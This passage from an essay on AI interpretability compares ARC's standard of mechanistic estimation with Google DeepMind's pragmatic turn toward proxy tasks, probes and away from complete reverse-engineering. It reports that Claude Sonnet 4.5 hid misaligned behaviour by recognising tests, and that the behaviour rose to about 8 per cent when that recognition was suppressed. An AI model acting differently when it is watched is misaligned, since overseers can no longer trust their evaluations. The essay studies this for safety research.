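An explanation can be useful without meeting ARC's standard. Gao and colleagues predicted which lists their bracket model would get wrong without estimating the model's overall accuracy, and ARC used its own incomplete analysis to design a more accurate network.

The standard also doesn't require any person to understand the model. ARC expects that explanations of large networks may be as long as the networks and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use these explanations to estimate the model's behaviour. Someone could therefore estimate a model's accuracy very well and still be unable to say how it works.

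In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that more researchers should work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It recommends that they measure their progress on a "proxy task", a test that can be run on today's models and gives clear feedback, and that they try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe.

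The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and came to think that measuring how accurately they reproduced activations had taught it little about their usefulness. It learned more from practical tests. The team had expected classifiers built from autoencoder entries to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody was looking for.

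*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes a success that needed only a partial understanding of the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, partly because it had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

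The team is particularly doubtful about toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 small, because findings about them may be quirks that don't carry over to the most advanced systems. It does not want all such work to stop, and accepts that more ambitious methods might succeed with time. According to a summary of an interview by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the most ambitious version of the field that Neel Nanda, the team's leader, once imagined is "probably dead".

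Supporters of more ambitious work object that researchers can rarely tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, one supporter argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team argues that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. Famous successes can't settle whether that is true, because they leave out the curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere.

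*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects instead that if researchers judge interpretability methods against simpler ones that ignore a model's internals, they will keep the methods that score well on the task, whether or not those methods produce any understanding. This risk is serious if the task is only to change a model's behaviour, but less so if the task is to predict something new about the model, which the Google DeepMind team also accepts as a proxy task.

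ARC's strongest reason for wanting more than partial understanding is that models can have rare failures. A model that behaves dangerously once in a billion inputs will probably pass every practical test, and a researcher may not know which part of it to examine. A good mechanistic estimate could reveal the danger even if no one has seen it happen. The results on random networks make this more plausible, but builders can't yet use the method to check a trained model.

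ARC also argues, less convincingly, that understanding these tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, because large models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks. A large model may do the same task in a simpler way because it has more neurons. ARC's hand-built solution needed 22 neurons, and the trained network may be hard to interpret partly because it has only 16. Gao and colleagues similarly found that widening their sparse models made the circuits smaller.

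Both sides agree that explanations of a model need a test with a measurable result, and that a convincing story is not enough. The 432-parameter challenge provides such a test, since anyone can compare an estimate with the result of a few thousand runs. A method that passed on many trained networks would be good evidence that ARC's approach works beyond random weights. It would still have to work on models thousands of times larger to be useful for even a small language model.
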